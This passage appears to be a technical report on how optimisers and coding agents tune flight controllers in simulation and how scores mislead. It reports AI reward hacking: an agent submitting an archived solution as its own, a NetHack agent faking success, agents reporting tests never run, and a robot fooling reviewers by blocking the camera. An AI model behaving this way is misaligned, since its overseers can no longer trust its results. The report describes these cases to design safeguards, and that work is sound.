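If the real drone has a delay of 100 milliseconds, the slower controller's phase margin falls by 18 degrees, to 47. The faster controller, which scored better in simulation, loses 88 degrees, more than its entire margin. Its oscillations then more than triple with each half-second cycle, so a one-centimetre wobble grows past a metre within two seconds and the drone crashes.

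Many drones respond faster than that. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) simulated a delay of 30 to 40 milliseconds, based on measurements of the deployed system. The faster controller could handle that delay if it were the only lag, but the motors also lag. Ferede and colleagues estimated a motor time constant of 40 milliseconds for both of their quadcopters. With that lag included, the faster controller can handle only 43 milliseconds of delay. At 35 milliseconds, it would have about 6 degrees of phase margin, so the drone would stay in the air but oscillate for a long time after every command.

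### Why optimisation widens the gap

Making the height controller faster reduces its settling time and its delay tolerance in the same proportion. The simulated score rewards the shorter settling time but doesn't account for the lost delay tolerance. With a real delay of 100 milliseconds, the drone becomes unstable once $k_p$ passes about 54 (with $k_d$ adjusted to keep the damping ratio at 0.7), but the simulated score keeps improving well beyond that point. A search that keeps raising the gains will eventually cross this limit, though a person choosing modest gains by hand might never reach it.

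Something similar happens with more realistic simulators. Fast flight usually scores well, so the search moves towards full thrust, steep tilts and high speeds, where engineers have the fewest measurements to check the model against. The search may also find behaviour that works only in the simulator. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that jerky commands may be optimal under idealised physics, but on a real drone they strain the rotors and weaken control. Its training therefore penalises them. A search can also exploit bugs in a simulator, but the gap between simulated and real performance widens even without them.

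There is a statistical reason too, which *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls simulation optimisation bias. Suppose the simulator's errors average out to zero, so that it overrates some controllers and underrates others. The search picks the highest score, so it tends to pick a controller that the simulator overrates. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta}\hat{J}(\theta)\right] \;\geq\; \max_{\theta} J(\theta)$$

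where $\theta$ stands for the controller's settings, $\hat{J}$ is its simulated score and $J$ is its true expected performance. As an illustration, take 100 controllers that are equally good in reality, and let the simulator misjudge each one independently, with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the winner's score will be about 12.5 points too high. Candidates in a real search resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but a loop that runs hundreds of trials gives it plenty of room.

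Coding agents may make this worse by trusting the simulator too much. In *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (Xie, Chen and Goldberg, 2026), Claude wrote programs that push letter-shaped blocks into position. The best controller succeeded in 99.4% of simulated trials, and during development the agent read the simulator's source code to find out why difficult letters failed. The study included no physical trials. The paper warns that coding agents typically treat the simulator as a complete and authoritative description of the task, and recommends treating it as an uncertain hypothesis instead.

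### Measuring the aircraft

The most direct remedy is to correct the model with measurements, which engineers call system identification. Ferede and colleagues flew each quadcopter by hand, recorded its commands and motion, and fitted the numbers in their equations to the recordings. The fit can reveal quirks that a design drawing would not show. On the smaller drone, for example, one of the four motors had about a quarter less effect on roll than the others.

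Engineers can measure delays in the same way. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) uses data from the real platform to estimate separate delays for the actuators, the joint sensors and the software that estimates velocity. Its simulator applies all of them during training. In the height example, a simulator with the measured 100-millisecond delay would show the faster controller causing uncontrolled oscillations, and the loop would discard it.

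Sometimes the simulator's equations have the wrong form, and no parameter values will make them match the real aircraft. Engineers can then train a second model to predict the remaining error and add its output to the simulator's. Aljalbout and colleagues describe this approach for high-speed quadrotors, where a neural network supplies the forces and torques that the aerodynamic equations miss. They also recommend repeating the cycle of training in simulation, testing on the real machine, and adjusting the simulator to match the results.

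A controller can still fail on the real aircraft after the simulation model is improved, because the search can adapt the controller to that one model. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes a trade-off in which a more accurate model can produce a better controller, but also one that transfers less well.

### Varying the physics during training

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's physics from one training flight to the next, which discourages a controller from fitting too closely to any single version. Ferede and colleagues tested how much variation a racing drone needs. They worked with two drones, one with about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the other, and used reinforcement learning to train neural networks that turn a drone's state directly into motor commands. For each drone, they trained one network on fixed, measured parameters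 and three with each parameter varied at random by up to 10%, 20% and 30% respectively. They also trained a general network on a parameter range wide enough to cover both drones.

Each network then flew a figure-eight course of gates three times, for 12 seconds each. The scores below are averages over those three flights and over simulated flights from the same starting positions. Higher scores are better.

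| Randomisation | Small drone, simulated | Small drone, real | Large drone, simulated | Large drone, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 8 | 99 | 13 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 90 | 71 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 74 | 63 |
| General network | 70 | 49 | 77 | 61 |

On both drones, the network trained with no randomisation scored best in simulation and worst in the air. The small drone passed five to seven gates before failing, compared with 46 in simulation. These networks had crashed in only 0.6% and 2% of 1,000 simulated flights, so more simulated testing would not have helped. With 10% randomisation, both drones flew the course and achieved their best real scores. Wider randomisation ranges further narrowed the gap between simulated and real performance but made the drones slower.

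Ferede and colleagues flew each network on one battery, from full charge to nearly empty, and the scores of the randomised networks barely changed. Three short flights per network are too few to distinguish the effects of 10% and 20% randomisation on the large drone, but the failure without randomisation is clear.

Randomisation also slows the controller in the height example. If engineers know that the delay is exactly 100 milliseconds, they can raise the controller's natural frequency to just under 7.4 radians a second before it becomes unstable. If they train for any delay between 50 and 150 milliseconds, the limit is 4.9, about a third lower, and it applies even when the drone's real delay is short. *E2E-Fly* describes the right amount of randomisation as an open question.

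Randomising a simulation's parameters over modest ranges can be enough when the model is good. Geles and colleagues varied thrust, drag and inertia by 10% and mass by 5%, and added a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds. With no further training, their drones flew at up to 22 metres a second, completed all 13 solo time trials and beat a five-time Swiss drone-racing champion. The flights took place indoors, and motion-capture cameras supplied each drone's position, so they didn't test the drones in wind or with poor navigation data. The simulations behind the Have Remy flight tests, which involved full-size aircraft, also used randomisation.

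Engineers can also use real results to choose the ranges. The method in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* trains a controller on one set of ranges, measures how well it does on the real machine, and uses that result to choose the next set. This can fail if the controller moves the machine too gently to reveal how the machine behaves.

### A second simulator and a few physical trials

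Before any physical test, engineers can run the finished controller in a second simulator with different physics code. A controller that works in only one of them probably depends on that simulator's details. Success in both is less conclusive, because both simulators may leave out the same effect. For example, if neither simulator models delay, the faster of two height controllers would perform better in both, even if delay made it worse on the real aircraft.

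Physical trials can reveal an effect that both simulators leave out. In *SimEX*, Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues (2026) used a few such trials to correct a single simulator, though for robot arms rather than aircraft. A coding agent improves a toolbox containing functions for seeing and moving and a written guide to their limits. For each job, a language model writes a new program that uses the toolbox. The low-level software that moves the arms stays fixed.

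The first stage takes place entirely in simulation. The agent invents its own tasks, varies details such as friction and the position of objects, and writes a test of success for each task. When it finds a weakness, it builds about ten practice tasks around it and edits the toolbox until the results improve. It also repeats a few tasks it solved earlier to check that the edit didn't break anything. Four copies of this process run in parallel for 20 rounds each. They can read descriptions of one another's ideas but can't copy code.

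In the second stage, each physical trial corrects the simulator as well as the toolbox:

1. The robot attempts the task once.
2. The simulator runs the same program, and the agent adjusts the simulator until it reproduces what went wrong.
3. The agent writes down several possible explanations and builds a repair for each, usually four in all.
4. The repairs run in the corrected simulator, both on a replay of the failed attempt and on new test scenes.
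5. The agent weighs the results and chooses one repair, or none, for the next physical attempt.

Each task allowed five physical trials, or about ten minutes of robot time, with a person resetting the scene between trials. The finished toolbox succeeded in 26 of 30 physical tests: 10 of 10 at moving plates into a container, 8 of 10 at folding a towel, and 8 of 10 at scanning barcodes. The best of the four other methods succeeded in 3 of 30, and simulation without any physical trials succeeded in 2. The ten minutes don't include computing time, which was more than five hours of language model time for each copy of the first stage.

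The best of the other methods, with 3 successes, was a version of *ENPIRE*, an Nvidia system in which coding agents improve a robot's policy directly on real hardware. This didn't test *ENPIRE* at full strength, because the original relies on long runs of physical trials with automatic resetting and scoring. The original reaches 99% success when it has eight attempts at a task. That approach suits a robot that can put a block back where it started, but an aircraft can't reset itself after a crash.

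Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues also ran a larger comparison in which a second simulator stood in for the real robot. On the barcode tasks, the full method succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 58% without the simulated testing of repairs and 24% without the open-ended first stage. But before any repairs, the toolbox failed almost every time in the second simulator. Anyone using this method on an aircraft would have to make the first few failures harmless, perhaps by flying a small drone inside a net.

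### How often simulated success carries over

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) surveys programs that AI agents write for machines, and finds that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. Its clearest example comes from *ReSkill* (Sun, Li et al., 2026). A coding agent developed programs for eight tasks in simulated copies of real scenes, and the researchers then ran them unchanged on a two-armed robot. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones, with every task losing one or two successes. With samples this small, the true loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 24 percentage points.

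Sun and colleagues traced each of the 18 real-world failures to the first step that went wrong. In six, the robot misread the scene, often because of reflections or hidden objects. In eight, it lost contact with an object or let it slip. In the other four, sensing errors made one step end too early or too late for the next.

Other studies report similar losses for arms on a fixed base. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), 8 of the 10 tasks that a program solved in simulation also worked on the real robot. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that every policy it tested did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. *RESET* (2026) compared four robots running programs that its developers had finished in simulation:

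| Robot in *RESET* | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 95% |
| xTrainer | 97% | 91% |
| ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 76% |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 84% | 33% |

The humanoid did so much worse because its body shifts whenever its arms move, and the programs didn't correct for this. This result is probably the most relevant to aircraft, because they have no fixed base either, and any drone that reaches for something will also move itself.

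*SO-101 Bench* concludes that simulated success rates are an upper limit on real ones, but that comparisons between policies carry over to the real robot. The comparisons did not carry over for Ferede and colleagues' drones, where the best network in simulation was the worst in flight. Training had fitted some networks more closely than others to one model of the drone, and a closer fit raises scores in tests on that model. An agent that optimises a flight controller in a simulator also tunes and tests it on the same model, so engineers shouldn't assume that its best candidate in simulation will be the best in the air.

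Simulated tests can be more informative when they score each part of a job separately. In 2026, Anthropic and Andon Labs reported results from Drone-Bench, which tests whether an AI model can write the software for an indoor drone to find and follow a person. Andon Labs recreated five parts of the job in simulation and set a baseline for each with programs written by people working with coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, beat the baseline on four parts in at least one of ten attempts, and its average score beat the baseline on three. On the fifth part, building a map from video, it reached only about 47% of the baseline.

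On the real drone, Fable 5's software detected and followed a person better than the baseline did. But errors in its map caused errors in locating the drone and planning its route, and the software flew the drone toward a wall where the map showed a doorway. The low mapping score was a sign of this weakness before the flight, but averaging the scores for all five parts would have hidden it.

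## Misleading scores and how to guard the evaluation

The drone networks that failed in the previous section scored well because they flew well in simulation. Other candidates get high scores that don't reflect their performance even in simulation. A candidate may start from easy conditions or trigger a bug in the physics code. The score may omit something important, or the agent may gain access to the scoring code or a stored answer. In each case the score rises without any improvement in the controller, and a more accurate model of the aircraft prevents only some of these failures.

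### Luck

A candidate's score depends partly on random draws, such as the starting position, the gusts and, for a neural network, the initial weights. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and each one's score is the true mean $\mu$ plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that all 100 scores fall below $\mu + z\sigma$ is $\Phi(z)^{100}$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single score does. This reaches one half when $z$ is about 2.46, and the average of the best score is slightly higher:

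$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of 100}] \approx \mu + 2.5\,\sigma$$

The figure is 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000. A longer search therefore produces a higher winning score even when the code has not improved.

The previous section applied the same arithmetic to errors in the simulated physics. Unlike luck, those errors stay with a controller however often it flies in the same simulator. When the evaluator flies the winner again with new random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws), the new random errors in its score are independent of the ones that made it win, so its expected score falls back to $\mu$. Averaging the scores from $K$ new flights reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$.

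Luck affects scores most when tests are small. Guo and colleagues' search scored each moon-landing program on ten episodes. A program that lands 70% of the time has a 2.8% chance of landing all ten. Among 100 such programs, there is a 94% chance that at least one lands all ten.

Using the same seed for every candidate does not solve the problem, because the winner then only has to suit one set of random draws. It also may not make the result repeatable. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe neural networks that flew a simulated F-16. Identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on two kinds of graphics processor. At 50 commands a second, these differences grew, and some fights ended with a different winner. To counter this, the team trained with rounded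 numbers, keeping six decimal places for the aircraft's state and two for the commands.

### AutoResearch's audit

Jain and Linares added three checks against luck to AutoResearch, their system for spacecraft problems. They first trained a baseline configuration with ten seeds and measured how much the score varied, which they call the seed noise. They then retrained each of the agent's leading configurations on ten seeds that the search hadn't used. A configuration passes if its new average beats the baseline average by at least two standard deviations of the seed noise and every new run meets the safety limits. Finally, they undid the agent's edits one at a time to see which mattered.

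Lower scores in the table are better. The rendezvous score is the average miss distance in metres, and the docking score adds a penalty for entering the forbidden sphere around the target.

| | Rendezvous | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline settings, ten seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Random search, best single run | 0.635 (of 60) | 6.46 (of 24) |
| Agent, best single run | 0.094 | 0.33 |
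| Agent, chosen configuration, ten new seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |

Testing on new seeds changed which configuration performed best on both problems. In docking, the configuration with the best single run, 0.33, averaged 0.61 on new seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network did better, averaging 0.38 with much less variation, so Jain and Linares chose it.

The chosen configurations beat the baseline by 15 standard deviations in rendezvous and 5.2 in docking. The rendezvous figure is high largely because the baseline was weak, succeeding in only about three-quarters of the test cases. The best run of the random search beat the same baseline by 13 standard deviations, though nobody repeated it on new seeds. The check therefore confirms that the agent's controller is better than the baseline, but not that the agent searched better than a random search would have. The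 agent also used longer training than the random search could try, and Jain and Linares call the comparison between the two searches suggestive.

The two searches differ more clearly on docking. None of the 24 random configurations met the safety and success limits. More than half had the safety filter switched off, and all of those entered the forbidden sphere. Those with the filter on stayed outside it but didn't learn to dock. The agent kept the filter on, and its chosen configuration met every limit on all ten new seeds. But the agent ran only one campaign per problem, so the results don't show how often it would do this well.

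Jain and Linares reversed the nine changes in the rendezvous campaign one at a time and found that five mattered individually: the number of example trajectories, the amount of training, the learning rate, and the width and depth of the network. Reversing any one of the other four seemed to have no effect, but reversing all four together nearly doubled the miss distance, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so they kept all four. In docking, more examples and more training were enough to pass the checks, and the wider network mainly made the result more consistent. An engineer reviewing the final controller can use these findings to distinguish the few changes that produced the result from the rest.

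### Faults in the simulator

New seeds can't reveal a fault in the simulator, because the fault raises the score on every seed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such cases, describes a classic example. In 1997, the researcher Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to design control software for the equipment that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. A good score required a quick stop with little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

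Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs were commanding a braking force that could have torn an aircraft apart on a real carrier. The number was too large for the memory set aside for it and rolled over to zero, as a 16-bit counter does when it passes 65,535. The simulator therefore calculated that the pilot had felt no force.

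Feldt noticed the fault because the results were too good for such a hard problem. If the overflow had improved the score by only 5%, he might well have accepted it. An evaluator can catch this particular error by stopping the simulated flight and scoring it as a failure when any value goes outside its physical range.

Errors from a simulator's time steps can also inflate scores. A simulator calculates motion in small steps, and the error in each step grows when something moves fast. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes simulated swimmers that twitched small body parts rapidly and gained speed from the accumulated errors. Simulated soft robots exploited time steps by shrinking to a few cells, because their simulator used longer steps for simpler bodies. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction pushed the robots along.

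An ordinary approximation can also change which controller ranks best. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, searched for spacecraft controllers that chase a manoeuvring target. Their model advanced one second at a time and left out the effect of thrust on position within that second. When they re-simulated 12 of the designs with the exact equations, the six that had ranked best finished further from the target than the other six. A low-compute way to look for this problem is to rerun the leading candidates with half the time step.

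*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects newer cases, mostly from games. In one, two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders learned to push ramps through the outer wall at a certain angle, which put them out of the seekers' reach. The seekers climbed on boxes and slid over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

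Researchers trained a neural network to imitate the game *Doom* and then trained a player inside the imitation. The player learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from ever shooting, which does not work in the real game. This case is more relevant to modern flight simulators because some high-speed drone simulators also use a neural network, for the aerodynamic forces that equations miss, as the previous section described. Such a network is reliable only for flights close to those in its training data, so an optimiser may find flight conditions where the network's errors raise the score. Engineers can limit the search to speeds and attitudes that the data cover, or treat any flight outside them as a failure.

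In another case, agents learning to fight in *StarCraft II* left the area where they had control. The game's built-in software, which was fairly competent, then took over and won the battles for them. A flight simulator could reward the same trick if it includes a backup controller. An evaluator should record which controller is flying at every moment and count a takeover against the candidate. Similarly, the AutoResearch docking score measures the network and the safety filter together, so it applies only to a spacecraft that carries both.

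Collections like these show that optimisers exploit faults in many kinds of simulator, but not how often, because people write down the surprising cases.

### Scores that leave something out

A simulator can work perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. In 2020, DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials pitted AI agents against one another, and finally against a human, in simulated gun fights between F-16s. The trials were meant to find out whether such agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White et al., 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event.

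Pope and colleagues, whose Lockheed Martin team came second, give the scoring rule. An aircraft does damage whenever its opponent is between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, in front of its nose. The damage per second at a distance of $d$ feet is

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

which rises from zero at 3,000 feet to one at 500 feet. An aircraft loses when its health runs out or when it drops below 1,000 feet.

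This score does not depend on the direction of the attack. Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent and stay there, but Heron's agent won by flying at its opponents and shooting as they approached. Pope and colleagues trained three networks for different parts of a fight and a fourth to choose among them. Two of the three got no reward for being behind the opponent and learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Only the third, which learned to stay behind the opponent, was penalized for flying too close.

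The score counts damage but not near misses, so it rewards head-on gun attacks, which military training rules forbid because the aircraft may collide. Two jets flying straight at each other at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet a second. They cross the whole firing zone in 1.85 seconds, and an accurate shooter does 0.93 units of damage in that time. The zone ends at 500 feet, which leaves the pilots 0.37 seconds to avoid each other.

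This scoring was reasonable for a first test of whether agents could learn to manoeuvre at all, but it would be a poor target for an agent that has to fly near people. The 5–0 result also overstates the advantage the agent would have in a real cockpit, because the simulator gave the agent its opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, while the pilot had to judge the fight by eye through a virtual-reality headset.

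Designers sometimes knowingly use an approximate score because the true objective is harder to compute. In some of their docking experiments, Jain and colleagues optimised a stand-in for the time within which they could prove that a spacecraft would dock. Two designs both had a stand-in score of 8,594, but the proven limit on docking time was 59 steps for one and 2,896 for the other. Calculating the true objective for the finalists is worthwhile even when it is too slow to calculate for every candidate.

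People can notice what a score omits more easily by watching the flight. Pope and colleagues had a former pilot and an Air Force officer watch recorded fights, and revised the rewards in response. But reviewers can also be fooled. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object. It learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Reviewers of a flight therefore need several camera angles and plots of the raw data.

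### Penalties and hard limits

Once engineers notice an omission, they can add it to the score as a penalty or make it a condition that every candidate must meet. If $J$ is performance and $C$ is the amount of rule-breaking, the two versions are

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \lambda\, C(\theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\theta \; J(\theta) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; C(\theta) = 0$$

The penalty weight $\lambda$ acts as a price. A candidate that gains more than the price by breaking the rule will come out ahead.

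Pope and colleagues used both in teaching their networks to stay off the ground. Dropping below 1,000 feet lost the fight outright. In training they also applied a penalty at each step that depended on the height $h$ in feet:

$$r_{\text{deck}} = -4\left[1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h-1300)/20}}\right]$$

The penalty was 2 points a step at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,200 feet. A well-aimed shot earned the most aggressive network up to about 3.7 points a step, so the reward for shooting could outweigh the penalty down to around 1,250 feet, which was 250 feet above the height at which the aircraft would lose. The network that switched between the other three needed the same penalty, because a badly chosen sequence of switches could take the aircraft too low even though each network had learned to avoid the ground.

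AutoResearch's docking problem shows why a penalty alone is not enough for safety. The score is

$$\text{score} = \bar d + 10\,\bar v$$

where $\bar d$ is the average final distance from the docking point in metres and $\bar v$ is the average fraction of time spent inside the forbidden sphere. Jain and Linares chose the factor of 10 so that a candidate couldn't buy accuracy with violations, and for long violations it works. But the evaluator averages over 128 flights of 240 steps each. One ten-second step inside the sphere on one flight adds 10 / (128 × 240), or about 0.0003, to the score. A candidate could make up for it by docking a third of a millimetre closer on average.

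The separate limits close this gap by requiring a configuration to succeed in at least 80% of cases and never enter the sphere on any test flight. Using these limits alone would make the search harder, because a configuration that barely touches the sphere would fail just like one that flies straight through it. With the penalty, the agent can see which of the two is closer to acceptable, but it may keep only configurations that meet the limits.

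A hard limit catches only violations of rules that someone wrote down, and only in the flights tested. For example, the AlphaDogfight simulator strictly enforced a minimum altitude, but this did not discourage head-on attacks.

### Keeping the agent away from the evaluator

An agent that can reach the scoring code or earlier results may improve its score without designing anything. In a trial run of the spacecraft docking study by Jain and colleagues, a coding agent found an archived solution and submitted it as its own. The team excluded that run and hid the archive, and a new run from the same starting seed gave a result 2.6 times worse.

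Search methods that don't use a language model can also produce misleading scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an evolutionary search that repaired faulty programs and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the evaluator gave perfect scores to that candidate and the others around it.

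Making the evaluator read-only in the docking trial would have stopped the deletion but not the copying, because the agent could read files that it had no permission to change. For later runs, Jain and colleagues let the agent see only files on an approved list, and gave each run its own home directory so that the agent couldn't find saved conversations from earlier sessions. They ran the evaluator as a separate service. The agent could send it a design and receive a result, but couldn't change the count of attempts or the records.

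AutoResearch can keep its scoring code in the same script as the settings because its agent only fills in values. This would be unsafe with an agent that writes whole programs, since its code could interfere with scoring code running in the same process. A controller written by such an agent should run in its own process, where it receives simulated sensor readings and returns commands, while another program calculates the score.

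Isolation also means deciding what the agent may know about the simulator. The block-pushing agent that Xie and colleagues tested found its simulator online by itself and read the source code to diagnose failures. Reading the code for diagnosis is legitimate, but the same access would reveal any quirk in the physics that a controller could exploit.

Some of the test conditions should stay secret for the same reason. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a researcher who used a separate test to remove digital organisms that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop reproducing until it was over. A flight controller could similarly specialise in a fixed set of gusts or starting positions. The 128 starting positions in AutoResearch are not used to train the network, but the agent receives a score from them after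 every experiment. A second set, which the engineers use only once, on the finished controller, would be a stricter test.

Complete logs make the other safeguards usable. Without a record of every attempt, nobody can tell whether a winning score is the best of five or the best of 500, or judge how much of it is due to luck. AutoResearch logs completed experiments and also records every proposal, including failed and invalid ones. Jain and colleagues also compared each submission with earlier winners. This catches exact copies but misses slightly altered ones, so they used it alongside isolation.

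As a last check, people outside the project can fly the frozen controller in a clean copy of the simulator, with new seeds and their own scoring program. This will expose a tampered score. Small differences are normal, as Pope and colleagues found with their two graphics processors, so the reviewers need to agree beforehand on how large a difference counts as a failure. A copied answer can still pass because it may be a good controller. The false claim is about who designed it, which reviewers can check only in the logs. A fault in the simulator will also go undetected unless the reviewers use different physics code.

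### Realistic simulators and adversarial audits

A more realistic simulator leaves fewer errors for an optimiser to exploit, but it can't add an objective that the score leaves out. The AlphaDogfight Trials used a detailed model of F-16 flight, and the agents still attacked head-on. Realism also takes more code, which may contain new faults. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes physicists who used a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms to search for low-energy structures. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists fixed the model, the search found another impossible arrangement, and they gave up on the collaboration.

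Engineers can look for such faults before the search finds them. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) uses coding agents to build robot simulators and other agents to audit them. One requirement is that no sequence of permitted actions may produce an infinite value or an impossible state, such as an object flying away. A builder agent writes the simulator and collects evidence that it works. Four auditors then rerun the experiments and report problems, and one of them also tries to break the simulator. The builder makes repairs, and the cycle runs three times.

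The audits are necessary because an agent without them may replace missing physics with an animation, adjust numbers until the motion looks right, or report tests that it never ran. Checking the simulation against measurements helps most. In a simulation of pouring wine, for example, the bottle has to empty at the rate that researchers measured for a real one. An aircraft simulation would be checked against recorded flights. An auditor should also try commands that no sensible pilot or controller would give, because Feldt's search reached the overflow that way.

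Audits can also find faults in the checking software. Jain and colleagues used language-model agents to run four hostile reviews of their own system. The reviews confirmed the underlying mathematics but found two defects, which the team corrected. Rounding could make a docking time one step too short, and a submitted file could forge part of a log so that the checker accepted a false proof.

These audits have weaknesses. Aggarwal and Welleck used the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, as builder and auditor, so both may overlook the same mistake. An auditor also stops after a few rounds, while an optimiser may try thousands of candidates. A simulator that passes an audit may still be exploited by a more capable agent. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to reach the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon of the game *NetHack*. It reported success in 40% of its games without leaving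 the first level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until another creature looked like the Oracle, which was enough to pass the automated success check. Earlier agents given the same task had not found this exploit, probably because they explored too little. Engineers should therefore repeat the audit whenever a stronger agent takes over the search.

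## Proofs and tests on the finished controller before flight

When the search stops, engineers freeze the winning version. They store the exact program, gains or network weights with a digital fingerprint that reveals any change, and run every later check on that copy. Proofs and tests can each catch faults that the other misses. A proof covers every state of a mathematical model of the aircraft, including states nobody thought to simulate. A test covers only the cases somebody runs, but it can use the real code on the real flight computer.

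### A quantity that always falls

A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because friction drains its energy. In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov turned this idea into a method of proof. An engineer can prove that a system settles at its target by finding a function $V$ of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. A Lyapunov function is one kind of certificate, a mathematical object whose properties, once checked, prove something about how a controller behaves.

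Take the height controller with gains of $k_p = 4$ and $k_d = 2.8$, whose height error obeys $\ddot e = -4e - 2.8\dot e$. The obvious candidate is the energy of the equivalent spring, $2e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot e^2$. It falls at a rate of $2.8\dot e^2$, which is zero at the top of each swing, when the drone stops for an instant. Adding a term that mixes error and speed removes this pause:

$$V = 1.243\,e^2 + 0.25\,e\dot e + 0.223\,\dot e^2$$

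This is positive everywhere except at the target, because 4 × 1.243 × 0.223 = 1.11 is larger than 0.25² = 0.06. Its rate of change is

$$\dot V = 2.486\,e\dot e + 0.25\,\dot e^2 + (0.25\,e + 0.446\,\dot e)\,\ddot e$$

Substituting the equation of motion for $\ddot e$ cancels the mixed terms and leaves, apart from rounding in the third decimal place,

$$\dot V = -(e^2 + \dot e^2)$$

So $V$ falls from every starting height and speed, and the drone always ends up at its target height. No number of simulated flights could prove this, because there are infinitely many starting points.

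A certificate can also give a deadline. This $V$ is never more than 1.258 times $e^2 + \dot e^2$, so it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-0.795t}$. For a climb of one metre, that proves the drone will be within 5 cm of its target after 7.6 seconds. The simulated drone took 1.45 seconds, so the guarantee is true but loose. A different certificate for the same gains does better:

$$W = 4e^2 + 2.8\,e\dot e + \dot e^2, \qquad \dot W = -2.8\,W$$

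A different certificate proves a settling time of 2.4 seconds for the same controller. A strong guarantee therefore requires choosing the certificate as carefully as the controller's gains.

### Searching for a controller together with its proof

In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain and colleagues built a search that chooses both at once. The name comes from proof-carrying code, a 1990s scheme in which a program's supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety rule. The recipient checks the proof instead of having to trust the supplier. Here the supplier is a language model or a classical search method.

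The researchers fixed the mathematical form of the controller and the certificate, so each candidate is only a list of numbers. On two of the three problems the form is

$$u = Kz, \qquad V(z) = z^\top P z, \qquad P = LL^\top$$

where $z$ holds the spacecraft's position and velocity relative to its target, $u$ is the thrust, $K$ holds the gains and $P$ defines the certificate. The search works on $K$ and $L$, and goes through four steps:

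1. Every third generation, the language model sees the best candidates so far with their scores and proposes eight new ones. Random mutation supplies the rest.
2. A checker tests each certificate in exact fractions. It tries to rewrite the required inequality as a sum of squares with positive weights, which takes milliseconds, and rejects the candidate if any weight fails to be positive.
3. Selection ranks certified candidates above uncertified ones, and the search can return only a certified design.
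4. For the best run of each method, a template turns the certificate into a proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs down to the rules of logic. This step needs no language model.

On the third problem, the search checked certificates with ordinary computer arithmetic, and the exact check came afterwards. All 158 designs that counted passed the exact check.

The docking problem covers roughly the last metre of an approach. The spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer, and the score is the number of one-second steps within which it is guaranteed to dock. If $V$ shrinks by a factor $\rho$ at every step, starts no higher than $c$ and is always at least $\alpha\|z\|^2$, that number is

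$$N = \min\{\,n : \rho^n c \le \alpha r^2\,\}$$

where $r$ is the docking tolerance, 2 cm of position and 2 cm a second of speed. A typical design from one of the stronger models had a $\rho$ of 0.772 and a guarantee of 38 steps.

In the pursuit problem, the target tries to escape and can accelerate at up to 0.01 m/s² in any direction. The score is the radius within which the chaser is guaranteed to eventually keep the target. The theorem covers every strategy the target could use, while a simulator can only sample them. In the attitude problem, a spacecraft turns to a commanded orientation. The score is the largest pointing error, starting from rest, inside the region where the certificate must decrease.

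Jain and colleagues compared four language models with classical methods given the same number of proposals. The figures are medians of 19 or 20 runs. Lower is better for docking and pursuit, and higher for attitude.

| Method | Docking, steps | Pursuit, radius | Attitude, degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
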